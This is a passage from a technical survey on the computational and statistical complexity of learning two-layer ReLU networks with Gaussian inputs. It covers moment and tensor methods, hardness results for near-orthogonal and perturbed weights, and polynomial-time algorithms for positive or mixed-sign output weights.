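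All these analyses start with tiny student weights or otherwise suppress the student's output early in training. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from weights of ordinary size and proves that the loss still falls in order of Hermite degree. Up to logarithmic factors, the student fits the mean by time about $1/k$, the degree-2 moment by a time of order 1, and the higher moments by time about $k$. Fitting the mean fixes the average squared length of the student's weight vectors, so from then on some neurons can grow only if others shrink. The theorem applies to training with weight decay and step sizes that are altered for a short interval. Ordinary gradient descent went through the same stages in an experiment with $d=100$, $k=20$ and 50,000 examples.

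| Work | Weight vectors | Output weights | Activation | Examples, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oko and colleagues | $\rho\lesssim1/k$, $k\lesssim\sqrt d$ | either sign, similar sizes | polynomials, $p>2$ | $kd^{p-1}$ |
| Ren and Lee | orthonormal, $k$ from polylogarithmic in $d$ up to $d$ | all equal | degree 2, then $L$ and above | $dk^{L-1}$ |
| *Emergence and scaling laws* | orthonormal, $k\le d^c$ for a small $c$ | positive, unequal | even, $p>2$ | $d^{p-1}\,\mathrm{poly}(k)/a_{\min}^2$ |
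| Zhou and colleagues | orthonormal, $k$ between about $\log^2d$ and $\log^3d$ | all equal | absolute value or smooth even | $d^{3+c}$ for any small $c>0$ |

Only the theorem of Oko and colleagues allows mixed signs, but it excludes the ReLU, whose information exponent is 1. They suggest handling lower-degree terms by first fitting a quadratic function and subtracting it from the labels. For ReLU networks with mixed signs and linearly independent weight vectors, the tensor algorithms above still have the more general guarantee.

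### Too many near-orthogonal neurons

When the number of near-orthogonal neurons far exceeds $d$, decomposition may become hard again. Mondelli and Montanari (2018), in *On the Connection Between Learning Two-Layer Neural Networks and Tensor Decomposition*, consider networks with $k$ neurons, where $k$ lies between $d^{3/2+\delta}$ and $d^{2-\delta}$ for some $\delta>0$. The weight vectors are random directions, shifted so that they nearly sum to zero, all output weights equal 1, and the activation is $\alpha_0+\alpha_1z+\alpha_3z^3$. The paper assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm can find even one component of a random degree-3 tensor with $k$ terms. Under this assumption, every polynomial-time learner that returns a network of the same form has almost the same error as a constant prediction.

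The directions are still near-orthogonal. For $d=1000$ and $k=100{,}000$, the largest inner product is about 0.2, and the coherence bound guarantees a large moment from degree 8 onward. But a cubic activation has no moments above degree 3. Mondelli and Montanari cite a decomposition algorithm for separated vectors that uses tensors up to degree $\log k/\log(1/\rho)$, which is nearly the threshold derived above. A ReLU network, unlike a cubic network, provides tensors of such degrees.

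The hardness result depends on requiring the learner to return a network of the same form. Without this requirement, linear regression can learn the target in polynomial time, because the target is a cubic polynomial in $d$ variables with roughly $d^3/6$ coefficients (about 170 million for $d=1000$). The result therefore shows that recovering the neurons may be hard even though PAC learning the same networks is easy.

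Oko and colleagues prove a lower bound for all statistical queries without that restriction. Let $k=d^{\gamma}$ for some fixed $\gamma>0$. For every exponent $A$, there is a class of near-orthogonal sums of constant-degree polynomials, with Gaussian label noise, for which learning requires either tolerance $d^{-A}$ or a number of queries exponential in a power of $d$. The proof uses a polynomial $g$ whose powers $g,g^2,\dots,g^K$ are all uncorrelated with the Hermite polynomials of degrees 1 to $L$. Each neuron contributes only a fraction $1/\sqrt k$ of the label, and the noise smooths any function of the label, so that function is close to a low-degree polynomial in one neuron's contribution. The terms of this polynomial are multiples of powers of $g$, so they are also uncorrelated with those Hermite polynomials. The bound is polynomial for each fixed class, but near-orthogonality alone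 does not limit its exponent.

### Slightly perturbed weights

The hard families depend on exact cancellation, which a small random change to the weights destroys. Suppose we add an independent random vector $\delta_i$ of length about $\tau$ to each weight vector of a ring with $r>2$. The unperturbed degree-2 moment is zero, so to first order in $\tau$ the new one is

$$c_2\sum_i a_i\big(w_i\delta_i^{\top}+\delta_iw_i^{\top}\big).$$

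This matrix has rank 4, and the space it spans contains the hidden plane. For a fixed number of neurons, a learner can detect it with a number of examples proportional to $d/\tau^2$. When $k$ is well below $d$, the perturbed weight vectors are also linearly independent, and the matrix they form has a smallest singular value of about $\tau$.

Awasthi and colleagues prove the general statement for two-layer ReLU networks with Gaussian inputs. An adversary chooses the weights, and random noise of inverse-polynomial size then perturbs them. Their algorithm learns the resulting network in polynomial time with high probability. For a constant $\ell$, they allow up to $0.99\binom{d+\ell-1}{\ell}$ neurons. With $d=1000$ and $\ell=2$, this is about 495,000 neurons, though the degree-6 tensor then has $10^{18}$ entries.

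The answer changes when the network has a second hidden layer. *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (Daniely, Srebro and Vardi, 2023) proves that, for Gaussian inputs, no polynomial-time algorithm learns ReLU networks with two hidden layers and a ReLU at the output, even after random perturbation of all the weights and biases. It follows that no polynomial-time algorithm learns these networks even when the smallest singular value of every weight matrix is required to be at least an inverse polynomial.

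The proof assumes that local pseudorandom generators exist. Each stretches $n$ random bits to $n^s$ bits, each computed from a constant number of the originals, and no efficient algorithm can reliably tell the result from truly random bits. Daniely and colleagues convert the generator's output into labels for a network, so that a successful learner would predict labels it had not seen and thereby distinguish the output from random bits. They build the network with a margin so that it withstands the perturbation. The neurons that decide the label receive an input of at most $-1$ when they should be off, and at least one receives an input of 2 or more when the network should detect something. The perturbation changes these inputs by at most $\tfrac12$.

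For two-layer networks, they prove hardness with perturbed weights only for non-Gaussian inputs. Each input coordinate is a bit that equals 0 with probability $1/\sqrt d$, plus a small amount of Gaussian noise.

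## Positive output weights: learning in polynomial time with arbitrary directions

Near-orthogonality and random perturbation both restrict the weight vectors. If all output weights are positive, no such restriction is necessary, because the moments of even degree cannot cancel. None of the terms $a_ia_j(w_i\cdot w_j)^t$ that make up the squared size of $\sum_i a_iw_i^{\otimes t}$ is negative when $t$ is even, so the total is at least $\sum_i a_i^2$ however crowded the directions are. The same holds along any single direction. For a unit vector $v$ and an even degree $t\ge2$, a learner can estimate

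$$\frac{1}{c_t}\,\mathbf{E}[y\,h_t(v\cdot x)]=\sum_i a_i\,(w_i\cdot v)^t,$$

and no neuron can reduce what another contributes to this sum.

If all 20 output weights of the ring with $r=10$ are $+1$, the matrix $\sum_i w_iw_i^{\top}$ is 10 times the identity on the hidden plane and zero perpendicular to it. In 1,000 dimensions, the degree-2 moment has two eigenvalues of about 2.8 and 998 of zero, so its top two eigenvectors span the plane. With the original alternating signs, every moment below degree 10 is zero.

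Positive output weights also keep $f$ from being small relative to the total output weight. The norm of $f$ is at least the mean label, $\sum_i a_i/\sqrt{2\pi}$, and at most $\sum_i a_i/\sqrt2$, so it lies between 0.40 and 0.71 times the total output weight. A constant number of labels is enough to estimate that total within a factor of 3, so a learner can aim for an error proportional to the norm of $f$.

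### Searching the span of the neurons

The June 2020 algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues estimates the degree-2 moment $M_2=c_2\sum_i a_iw_iw_i^{\top}$ and takes the space $V$ spanned by the top $k$ eigenvectors of the estimate $\widehat M$. Suppose $\widehat M-M_2$ stretches no vector by more than $\eta$. Let $q$ be the part of $w_i$ perpendicular to $V$. Since $M_2$ has rank at most $k$, all eigenvalues of $\widehat M$ after the first $k$ are at most $\eta$. Therefore

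$$c_2a_i|q|^4\;\le\;q^{\top}M_2\,q\;\le\;q^{\top}\widehat M q+\eta|q|^2\;\le\;2\eta|q|^2,$$

and $|q|^2\le 2\eta/(c_2a_i)$, or about $7.1\,\eta/a_i$. Every neuron whose output weight is not negligible thus lies close to $V$. The first inequality drops all neurons except $w_i$ and uses $q\cdot w_i=|q|^2$. This is the only place where the signs matter. If some output weights were negative, the other neurons could cancel the contribution of $w_i$, and $V$ could miss it completely.

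The remaining problem has $k$ dimensions, and the learner solves it by running the grid search described earlier within $V$. The grid has $(k/\epsilon)^{O(k)}$ points for each of the $k$ weight vectors, so the search takes $(k/\epsilon)^{O(k^2)}$ time, which is polynomial in $d$ only for $k$ up to about $\sqrt{\log d}$. The algorithm returns a network of $k$ neurons with positive output weights and tolerates random label noise. It also works for other nonnegative activations if their slope is bounded and their degree-2 Hermite coefficient is positive.

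The vectors perpendicular to $V$ correspond to linear functions that nearly vanish on the neurons. *Small Covers for Near-Zero Sets of Polynomials and Learning Latent Variable Models* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2020) extends the idea to polynomials of higher degree. Let $P$ be a polynomial whose terms all have degree $s$. The learner can compute $\sum_i a_iP(w_i)^2$ from the Hermite moment of degree $2s$. With positive output weights, this sum is zero only if $P$ vanishes at every neuron. The learner collects all polynomials that make the sum nearly zero and looks for neurons near their common zeros.

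For example, with 20 orthonormal neurons in a 20-dimensional space, only the zero linear function vanishes at every neuron, so the linear method has to search all 20 dimensions. But in coordinates along the neurons, the 190 products $x_ix_j$ with $i\ne j$ also vanish at every neuron, and their only common zeros are the points on the 20 coordinate axes, which narrows the search to those axes.

For $k$ neurons in any position, Diakonikolas and Kane prove that $(k/\epsilon)^{O(s^2k^{1/s})}$ small balls cover the region near the common zeros. Taking $s$ close to $\log k$ makes $k^{1/s}$ a constant, which leaves $(k/\epsilon)^{O(\log^2k)}$ candidate directions. The learner then returns a positive combination of ReLUs along these directions. It runs in time quasi-polynomial in $k$, with an exponent that grows like a power of $\log k$.

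### High-degree moments in compressed form

Diakonikolas and Kane (2024), in *Implicit High-Order Moment Tensor Estimation and Learning Latent Variable Models*, avoid writing out the $d^t$ entries of a degree-$t$ moment by storing only a compressed description. Arrange the entries of $\sum_i a_iw_i^{\otimes 2t}$ in a square matrix with $d^t$ rows:

$$\sum_i a_i\,w_i^{\otimes t}\big(w_i^{\otimes t}\big)^{\top}.$$

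Because the output weights are positive, the columns of this matrix span the same space as the $k$ tensors $w_i^{\otimes t}$, which has dimension at most $k$. Given a basis for this space, the next tensors, $w_i^{\otimes t}\otimes w_i$, lie in a known space of dimension at most $kd$. Restricted to that space, the next matrix has only $kd$ rows. The learner estimates this matrix, keeps its top $k$ eigenvectors as the new basis, then repeats the process at the next degree. For $k=20$ and $d=1000$, each stage involves a matrix with 20,000 rows, or $4\times10^8$ entries, while the full moment of degree 20 has $10^{60}$ entries.

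The 2024 algorithm uses these moments to approximate the Hermite expansion of the network. Its running time grows by a constant factor with each degree, and approximating a ReLU requires degrees up to a power of $1/\epsilon$. The total time is therefore $\mathrm{poly}(d,k)\,2^{\mathrm{poly}(1/\epsilon)}$, which is polynomial in $d$ and $k$ even if $\epsilon$ shrinks like a small power of $1/\log(dk)$. At much higher accuracy, such as $\epsilon=1/d$, the quasi-polynomial algorithm is faster.

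| Work | Running time | What the algorithm returns |
|---|---|---|
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, June 2020 | $\mathrm{poly}(d/\epsilon)+(k/\epsilon)^{O(k^2)}$ | $k$ ReLUs with positive output weights |
| Diakonikolas and Kane, later in 2020 | $\mathrm{poly}(dk/\epsilon)+(k/\epsilon)^{O(\log^2k)}$ | a positive combination of quasi-polynomially many ReLUs |
| Diakonikolas and Kane, 2024 | $\mathrm{poly}(d,k)\,2^{\mathrm{poly}(1/\epsilon)}$ | a polynomial in compressed form |
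| Diakonikolas and colleagues, October 2026 | $\mathrm{poly}(d,k,1/\epsilon)$ | a linear function plus at most $k$ absolute values |

### Rough directions from a random contraction

The October 2026 algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues uses high-degree moments to locate the neurons instead of approximating the whole function. A degree of order $\log(k/\epsilon)$ is enough for this, so a running time exponential in the degree is still polynomial in $k/\epsilon$.

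We can scale the network so that every output weight is at most 1. Neurons with output weight below $\lambda=\epsilon/(4k)$ contribute less than $\epsilon/4$ in total, so the algorithm only has to find the others, which are called heavy. It first subtracts the linear part of the labels, as described earlier, so that each direction matters only up to sign.

The algorithm then draws a random vector $u$ and contracts all but two indices of the moment of degree $2m+2$ with copies of $u$. After division by the Hermite coefficient, the result is the matrix

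$$A_u=\sum_i a_i\,|w_i\cdot u|^{2m}\,w_iw_i^{\top}.$$

The tensor method for linearly independent neurons used the same contraction at degree 4. The higher degree here amplifies small differences between neurons. Suppose $|w_1\cdot u|$ is larger by a factor of $1+\xi$ than $|w_j\cdot u|$ for every neuron $w_j$ that is not nearly parallel to $w_1$. Raising to the power $2m$ turns this factor into $(1+\xi)^{2m}$. If $m$ is at least $\log(k/\lambda)/\log(1+\xi)$, all those neurons together contribute at most a fraction $\lambda/k$ of what $w_1$ and its near-parallel neighbours contribute. The top eigenvector of $A_u$ then has inner product at least 0.99 with $w_1$ or $-w_1$, so it is within about 8 degrees of one of them.

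The algorithm can handle neurons nearly parallel to $w_1$ because each adds a positive multiple of almost the same matrix, $w_1w_1^{\top}$. It can treat the whole cluster as one neuron, so the directions need not be separated. If the output weights had mixed signs, the contributions within a cluster could cancel, and neurons outside it would then determine the eigenvector.

A suitable $u$ is not too rare. If $u$ is Gaussian, $w_1\cdot u$ exceeds a large multiple of $\sqrt{\log k}$ with probability at least an inverse polynomial in $k$. For another neuron's inner product with $u$ to come close, the part of $u$ that is independent of $w_1\cdot u$ must also be unusually large, and the chance of this happening for any of the $k$ neurons is below one half. Polynomially many random vectors therefore give a list with a rough direction for every heavy neuron, along with many useless ones. If the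 neurons span only about $\log k$ dimensions, as in a ring, the learner can skip the contraction, because polynomially many random directions in the span include one near each neuron.

Estimating $A_u$ is harder. A random real unit vector in $k$ dimensions typically has squared overlap $1/k$ with a neuron, so the entries of $A_u$ are of order $k^{-m}$. Since $m$ grows like $\log(k/\epsilon)$, the straightforward estimate takes quasi-polynomially many examples. Diakonikolas and colleagues reduce this to polynomially many by combining the compressed moments with complex random vectors. They illustrate the advantage with an error term that turns two copies of $u$ into the number $u^{\top}u$. For a real Gaussian vector in 1,000 dimensions this number has mean square $d^2+2d$, about a million. For $u=(p+iq)/\sqrt2$ with independent real Gaussian vectors $p$ and $q$, we get

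$$u^{\top}u=\tfrac12\big(|p|^2-|q|^2\big)+i\,p\cdot q.$$

The two large squares nearly cancel, and the mean square is only $2d$, or 2,000. The average of $|w_i\cdot u|^2$ is 1 in both cases, so the signal is no weaker.

### Refining, testing and pruning

An error of 8 degrees is far too large for accurate prediction. To improve a candidate $v$, the algorithm constructs a new learning problem in which the neurons are the corrections that $v$ still needs. It keeps an example $x$ with probability

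$$\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12(\gamma^{-2}-1)(v\cdot x)^2\Big)$$

for a small number $\gamma$, and discards it otherwise. A fraction $\gamma$ of the examples survives. Along $v$ the surviving inputs have standard deviation $\gamma$, and in all other directions they are still standard Gaussian. Stretching the coordinate along $v$ by $1/\gamma$ makes the whole input standard Gaussian again.

Write a neuron as $w_i=\cos\theta\,v+\sin\theta\,w_i'$, where $w_i'$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $v$. In the new coordinates its weight vector is

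$$\gamma\cos\theta\,v+\sin\theta\,w_i',$$

which points almost exactly along $w_i'$ if $\gamma$ is much smaller than $\sin\theta$. The length of this vector moves into the output weight, which becomes about $a_i\sin\theta$ and stays positive. The surviving examples therefore come from another positive ReLU network, and the same contraction method finds rough directions for its neurons. Because $\sin\theta$ shrinks as the candidates improve, the search must eventually detect output weights of order $(\epsilon/k)^2$.

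Suppose $v$ is within an angle $R$ of $w_i$, and the new list contains a vector $g$ whose inner product with $w_i'$ is at least 0.9 in absolute value. The algorithm rotates $v$ by $4R/5$ toward $g$ and, separately, toward $-g$. If the angle between $v$ and $w_i$ is between $3R/5$ and $R$, rotating $v$ by that amount exactly toward $w_i'$ would bring it within $R/5$ of $w_i$. The error in $g$ adds at most $2R/5$, so one of the two rotated vectors, or $v$ itself, is within $3R/5$ of $w_i$. Three repetitions reduce the radius to $0.216R$.

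The useful direction on a list is not known in advance, so the algorithm has to try them all. It discards bad candidates by estimating $\sum_i a_i(w_i\cdot v)^t$ for an even degree $t$. Let $R'=0.216R$. If some heavy neuron is within $R'$ of $v$, the sum is at least $\lambda\cos^tR'$. If every neuron is farther away than $1.005R'$, the sum is less than half that bound when $t$ is about $400\log(k/\lambda)/R'^2$. The algorithm can use such a high degree because the test polynomial depends only on the single variable $v\cdot x$, and $\cos^tR'$ is still at least an inverse polynomial in $k/\lambda$. This step also needs positive output weights, since negative terms from other neurons could otherwise cancel a nearby neuron's contribution to the sum.

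Many of the remaining candidates may be near the same neuron. If the algorithm kept them all, the list would grow by a polynomial factor in each round and become quasi-polynomially long. It therefore goes through the list and keeps a candidate only if it is more than $2.02R'$ from every candidate already kept. Each candidate that passed the test is within $1.005R'$ of some neuron, and no two kept candidates can be within $1.005R'$ of the same neuron, so at most $k$ remain. Every discarded candidate is within $2.02R'$ of a kept one, so every heavy neuron is within $3.02R'$, or about $0.65R$, of a kept candidate.

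Each round reduces the radius by about a third. For $k=20$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, 17 rounds bring it from the initial 78 degrees down to $\lambda=0.00125$ radians. The last step fits nonnegative coefficients $\alpha_j$ for the final candidates $v_j$ by minimizing the average of

$$\Big(y-g\cdot x-\tfrac12\sum_j\alpha_j|v_j\cdot x|\Big)^2,$$

where $g$ is now the estimated degree-1 moment. This is a convex problem with at most $k$ unknowns. If several neurons are closer together than the final radius, they can share one candidate, whose coefficient can be the sum of their output weights. Parameter recovery would require telling these neurons apart, but replacing them all by the shared candidate barely changes the predictions.

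The proof gives a polynomial running time, but the constants are very large. For $k=20$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the contraction uses a moment of degree at least 5,820, and the bound on the number of examples per test grows like $(k/\lambda)^{810}$, up to logarithmic factors.

### Output width and arbitrary label noise

*Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs* (Zheng, 2026) also gives polynomial-time algorithms for arbitrary directions. Both papers appeared in October 2026. Zheng's algorithms return ReLU networks with positive output weights and no separate linear term, and their running time is measured in exact operations on real numbers.

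One theorem assumes that the average label at each input is $f(x)$, where $f$ is a positive network with $k$ neurons and total output weight at most 1. The algorithm reaches squared error $\epsilon$ with at most $k+\min(k,d)$ neurons, which is 40 when $k=20$ and $d=1000$. The number of examples is proportional to $1+\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ bounds the noise variance averaged over all inputs. The variance at individual inputs may be arbitrarily large.

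The other theorem allows any labels whose mean square has a known bound. Let $\mathcal V$ be the average variance of the label around its mean at each input, and let $\mathcal A$ be the squared distance from that mean to the nearest positive network with $k$ neurons and total output weight at most 1. Zheng obtains a network $h$ with $O(k\log(2/\epsilon))$ neurons and

$$\mathbf{E}[(y-h(x))^2]\le\mathcal V+Ck^3\log^{9/2}(2k/\epsilon)\,\mathcal A+\epsilon$$

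for a constant $C$. Random noise enters with coefficient 1, so it costs no more than it would cost the best possible predictor. A mismatch between the average labels and the network costs much more, since its coefficient grows like $k^3$. Agnostic learning in the strict sense would require a coefficient of 1 here too. All networks in the class have mean square at most $\tfrac12$, so the bound improves on predicting zero only if $\mathcal A$ is below about $1/k^3$, up to constants and logarithms.

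### Why the method does not extend to mixed signs

The October 2026 algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues can run on correlational queries alone, and so can the June 2020 algorithm. The moments and the test are averages of $y$ times a function of $x$. In the rejection step, whether an example is kept depends only on $x$, so an average over the surviving examples is a correlational query divided by $\gamma$. In the final regression, expanding the square shows that the best coefficients depend on the labels only through $\mathbf{E}[y\,|v_j\cdot x|]$ and the degree-1 moment.

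The lower bound for the ring therefore applies to any modification of these algorithms that still uses only correlational queries. With alternating signs, the method fails at the start because the degree-2 moment is zero, so the compression has no subspace from which to build the higher moments. An algorithm for mixed signs must either have complexity $d^{\Omega(k)}$ or use the labels in a way that correlational queries do not allow.

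## Mixed signs and few neurons: algorithms that match the bound

The $d^{\Omega(k)}$ bound allows polynomial time for every fixed number of neurons, and three algorithms from 2023 achieve it for arbitrary signs and directions. *Learning Narrow One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (Chen, Dou and colleagues, 2023) gave the first, which takes time $(d/\epsilon)^{h(k)}$ with $h(k)=k^{O(\log^2k)}$. Earlier algorithms needed conditions on the weights or took time exponential in $1/\epsilon$ even for constant $k$. Three months later, *A faster and simpler algorithm for learning shallow networks* (Chen and Narayanan, 2023) improved the time to $(dk/\epsilon)^{O(k^2)}$, and Diakonikolas and Kane reached $(dk/\epsilon)^{O(k)}$. All three algorithms can run on correlational queries, so the ring family's lower bound applies to them, and the exponent $O(k)$ is optimal up to a constant factor.

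### Measuring error when neurons nearly cancel

These running times use the earlier convention of a total output weight of at most 1 and an absolute error $\epsilon$. The three-neuron example that motivated this convention was

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(u\cdot x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(v\cdot x)-\mathrm{ReLU}((u+v)\cdot x).$$

Let $\theta$ be the angle between the unit vectors $u$ and $v$. The function is nonzero only if $u\cdot x$ and $v\cdot x$ have opposite signs, which happens with probability $\theta/\pi$, and it then equals the smaller of $|u\cdot x|$ and $|v\cdot x|$. Integrating over the two wedges where the signs differ gives

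$$\|f\|^2=\frac{\theta-\sin\theta}{\pi}\approx\frac{\theta^3}{6\pi}.$$

The total output weight stays near 4 however small $\theta$ is, because $u+v$ has length nearly 2.

For $\theta=0.001$, about one label in 3,100 is nonzero and the norm of $f$ is about $7\times10^{-6}$. The learner would have to wait for these rare labels to achieve a small relative error, but not to achieve a small absolute error. If we divide $f$ by 4 and set $\epsilon=0.001$, the learner can return zero unless $\theta$ exceeds about 0.067. At that angle, one label in 47 is nonzero.

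Because of near-cancellation, a learner also cannot find the plane of $u$ and $v$ from a reasonable number of examples when $\theta$ is small. In general, a learner cannot recover the span of all the weight vectors, but it can look for a subspace that contains everything that matters for prediction.

### Separating clusters of neurons

The algorithm of Chen and colleagues contracts moments with a random unit vector $g$, as the methods for linearly independent neurons and for positive output weights do. The degree-$(2\ell+2)$ moment gives the matrix

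$$A_\ell=\sum_i a_i\,(w_i\cdot g)^{2\ell}\,w_iw_i^{\top}.$$

With mixed signs any one of these matrices may be zero, so the analysis combines several. Let $z_i=(w_i\cdot g)^2$ and take a polynomial $p(z)=\sum_\ell p_\ell z^\ell$. Then

$$\sum_\ell p_\ell A_\ell=\sum_i a_i\,p(z_i)\,w_iw_i^{\top}.$$

If $p(z_i)$ is the sign of $a_i$ for every neuron, the result is $\sum_i|a_i|w_iw_i^{\top}$, and the learner can proceed as if all output weights were positive. Some polynomial of degree at most $k-1$ takes these values whenever the $z_i$ are distinct. But if two neurons with opposite signs have $z$-values of 0.10 and 0.11, the polynomial must change by 2 over a distance of 0.01, so its slope reaches at least 200 in absolute value. Closer $z$-values require still larger coefficients, which multiply the estimation errors in the matrices $A_\ell$.

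An obvious remedy is to merge neurons that are close together into one neuron with their combined output weight. If the merged groups are a distance $\gamma$ apart, the coefficients of $p$ can be as large as about $\gamma^{-k}$, so merging is safe only if the neurons within each group are closer than about $\gamma^k$. Such a $\gamma$ always exists. If we search from a very fine scale to coarser ones, each scale that fails has two groups that merge at the next, which can happen fewer than $k$ times. But this $\gamma$ may be extremely small, so the argument gives only a bound of $(d/\epsilon)^{k^{O(k)}}$.

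Chen and colleagues improve on this by learning the network in stages. In each stage they look only for neurons that have a gap around them at some scale, which can differ from neuron to neuron. They subtract those neurons from the labels and continue with the rest. They prove that $O(\log k)$ stages are enough. But an error of $\xi$ in one stage can grow to about $\xi^{1/k^{\Theta(\log k)}}$ in the next, and compounding this over all stages gives the exponent $k^{O(\log^2k)}$. The algorithm uses no moment of degree above $2k+2$, so the large exponent comes from the accuracy required.

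Chen and Narayanan show that one stage is enough if the proof uses a different polynomial. Let $S$ be a cluster of neurons whose $z$-values are separated from all the others, and set

$$p(z)=\prod_{j\notin S}\Big(1-\prod_{i\in S}\frac{z-z_i}{z_j-z_i}\Big).$$

For a neuron in $S$, each inner product contains a zero factor, so $p=1$. For a neuron $j$ outside $S$, the inner product belonging to $j$ equals 1, so $p=0$. The denominators contain only distances between a neuron inside the cluster and one outside, so neurons within the cluster may be arbitrarily close. With $z$-values of 0.10 and 0.11 inside and 0.50 outside,

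$$p(z)=1-\frac{(z-0.10)(z-0.11)}{0.156},$$

and no coefficient is larger than 6.5.

The combined matrix is now exactly $\sum_{i\in S}a_iw_iw_i^{\top}$. Replacing the cluster by a single direction introduces an error proportional to the cluster's width, but the coefficients of $p$ no longer multiply that error, so one fixed scale works for all clusters.

The learner estimates $A_0,\dots,A_{k^2}$, keeps each matrix's eigenvectors with non-negligible eigenvalues, and finds a subspace $V$ of dimension at most $k$ that captures nearly all of them. It does not need to compute $p$. If $V$ missed the direction of some cluster, every $A_\ell$ would be nearly zero in that direction, and so would their combination. That can happen only if the cluster's output weights nearly sum to zero, in which case the cluster hardly affects the predictions. The learner then runs a grid search in $V$ to produce a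 list of candidate networks.

The learner uses correlational queries to choose the best candidate $h$ by maximizing $\mathbf{E}[2y\,h(x)-h(x)^2]$, which equals the constant $\mathbf{E}[y^2]$ minus the squared error.

The polynomial for a cluster of $|S|$ neurons has degree $|S|(k-|S|)$, which can reach $k^2/4$, so the algorithm estimates moments of degree up to about $2k^2$ and takes $d^{O(k^2)}$ time. For the ring, merging opposite pairs leaves a single neuron in each cluster, so the degree is only $O(k)$. Chen and Narayanan note that their running time matches the lower bound on this family.

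### Why moments of degree $O(k)$ are enough

Diakonikolas and Kane reduce the exponent to $O(k)$ for every network by directly measuring how much the moments depend on each direction. Their algorithm has three steps.

1. Estimate the Hermite moments $M_1,\dots,M_{4k}$ to accuracy $(\epsilon/k)^{Ck}$, for a large constant $C$.
2. For a direction $v$, contract one index of each moment with $v$ and add up the squared sizes of the results, which gives $Q(v)=\sum_{t=1}^{4k}\|M_tv\|^2$. Let $V$ be the span of the top $k$ eigenvectors of this quadratic form.
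3. Project the inputs onto $V$ and fit a polynomial there, by estimating the Hermite moments within $V$ up to a degree proportional to $\epsilon^{-4/3}$.

With exact moments, $Q$ is zero in every direction perpendicular to all the neurons. The neurons span at most $k$ dimensions, so all but the $k$ largest eigenvalues of the estimated $Q$ are tiny. Every moment up to degree $4k$ is therefore nearly zero in every direction that $V$ leaves out.

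Confining the polynomial to $V$ greatly reduces the computation in the third step. For $\epsilon=0.1$, ignoring the constant, the degree is 22. A polynomial of that degree has about $10^{45}$ coefficients in 1,000 variables but only 14,950 in four. Finding the subspace still takes a lot of computation, since for four neurons the degree-16 moment has about $5\times10^{34}$ distinct entries.

The proof still has to deal with the moments between degree $4k$ and $\epsilon^{-4/3}$, which played no part in the choice of $V$. If they could be large in a direction that $V$ leaves out, the fitted polynomial would miss them. A version with numbers instead of tensors shows why this cannot happen. Take numbers $z_1,\dots,z_k$ between $-1$ and 1 and weights $a_i$ of any size and sign, and let

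$$\mu_t=\sum_{i=1}^k a_iz_i^t.$$

Each $z_i$ is a root of the polynomial $\prod_j(z-z_j)$, so its $k$-th power is a combination of its lower powers. Multiplying that relation by $a_iz_i^{t-k}$ and adding over $i$ gives

$$\mu_t=e_1\mu_{t-1}-e_2\mu_{t-2}+\dots\pm e_k\mu_{t-k},$$

where $e_j$ is the sum of all products of $j$ different $z$'s. The first $k$ values $\mu_0,\dots,\mu_{k-1}$ thus determine all later ones.

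Bounding this relation one step at a time gives a hopeless estimate. For $k=2$ we have $|e_1|\le2$ and $|e_2|\le1$, which allows $\mu_t$ to grow by a factor of 2.4 per step. If $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are at most 1 in size, all we learn about $\mu_{100}$ is that it is below $10^{38}$. It is much better to write $\mu_t$ directly in terms of $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ before taking absolute values:

$$\mu_t=\big(z_1^{t-1}+z_1^{t-2}z_2+\dots+z_2^{t-1}\big)\mu_1-z_1z_2\big(z_1^{t-2}+\dots+z_2^{t-2}\big)\mu_0.$$

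For $t=2$ this reads $(z_1+z_2)\mu_1-z_1z_2\mu_0$, which does equal $a_1z_1^2+a_2z_2^2$. The first bracket has $t$ terms and the second has $t-1$, all at most 1 in size, so

$$|\mu_t|\le(2t-1)\max(|\mu_0|,|\mu_1|).$$

For $t=100$ the factor is 199. Two nearly equal numbers close to 1, with huge weights of opposite sign, come arbitrarily close to this bound, and even then the growth is only linear in $t$.

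For general $k$, Cramer's rule expresses the coefficient of each $\mu_s$ as a quotient of two determinants, both of which approach zero when two of the $z_i$ approach each other. Schur polynomials enter here. Up to sign, the quotient is a Schur polynomial in the $z_i$, which has no denominator and no negative coefficients. Its size is therefore largest when every $z_i$ equals 1. Diakonikolas and Kane bound its value at that point and obtain, for $t\ge k$,

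$$|\mu_t|\le\binom{t}{k-1}(2k)^k\max_{s<k}|\mu_s|.$$

The growth is polynomial in $t$ for each fixed $k$, however close together the $z_i$ are.

The argument carries over to tensors if each product of the $z_i$ becomes a symmetrized product of vectors. Let $P$ be the projection onto $V$. The proof applies the bound to

$$\sum_{i=1}^k a_i\big(w_i^{\otimes t}-(Pw_i)^{\otimes t}\big),$$

which measures how much the degree-$t$ moment loses when the learner looks only at $V$. This is a sum of $2k$ tensor powers. Above degree 1 only even degrees matter for the ReLU, so the proof treats each $w^{\otimes2}$ as one vector, and the first $2k$ even degrees, from 0 to $4k-2$, control all the rest. At those degrees the difference is small by the choice of $V$. For $t$ up to order $\epsilon^{-4/3}$ it can grow by at most a factor of $(k/\epsilon)^{O(k)}$, and the accuracy demanded in the first step is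 high enough to absorb that.

The recurrence also completes an earlier argument, which showed that some low-degree moment of a nonzero network must be nonzero but not how small it could be. If a network's even moments below degree $2k$ are all tiny, its moments must stay tiny well beyond that degree, so its nonlinear part has almost no effect on predictions. Because of the ring, a moment method cannot stop at a much lower degree.

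The learner returns a polynomial on $V$, not a two-layer network. Diakonikolas and Kane expect that a version with running time $(dk/\epsilon)^{O(k^2)}$ could return a sum of slightly smoothed ReLUs, but they do not prove it. They also knew of no obstacle to an algorithm polynomial in $k$ that goes beyond correlational queries. A later section discusses this possibility.

### Learners that choose their inputs

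The ring is no longer hard to learn if the learner can choose an input $x$ and ask for $f(x)$. The earlier example of 20 neurons in 1,000 dimensions required about $10^{17}$ correlational queries. The function is linear in each sector, so its values at 1,001 neighbouring points give its exact gradient, which lies in the hidden plane. Gradients at two random points span the plane unless the points fall in the same or opposite sectors, which happens one time in ten. About 2,000 function values therefore usually reveal the plane. Random examples don't include such neighbouring points, because two independent Gaussian inputs in 1,000 dimensions are typically about 45 apart.

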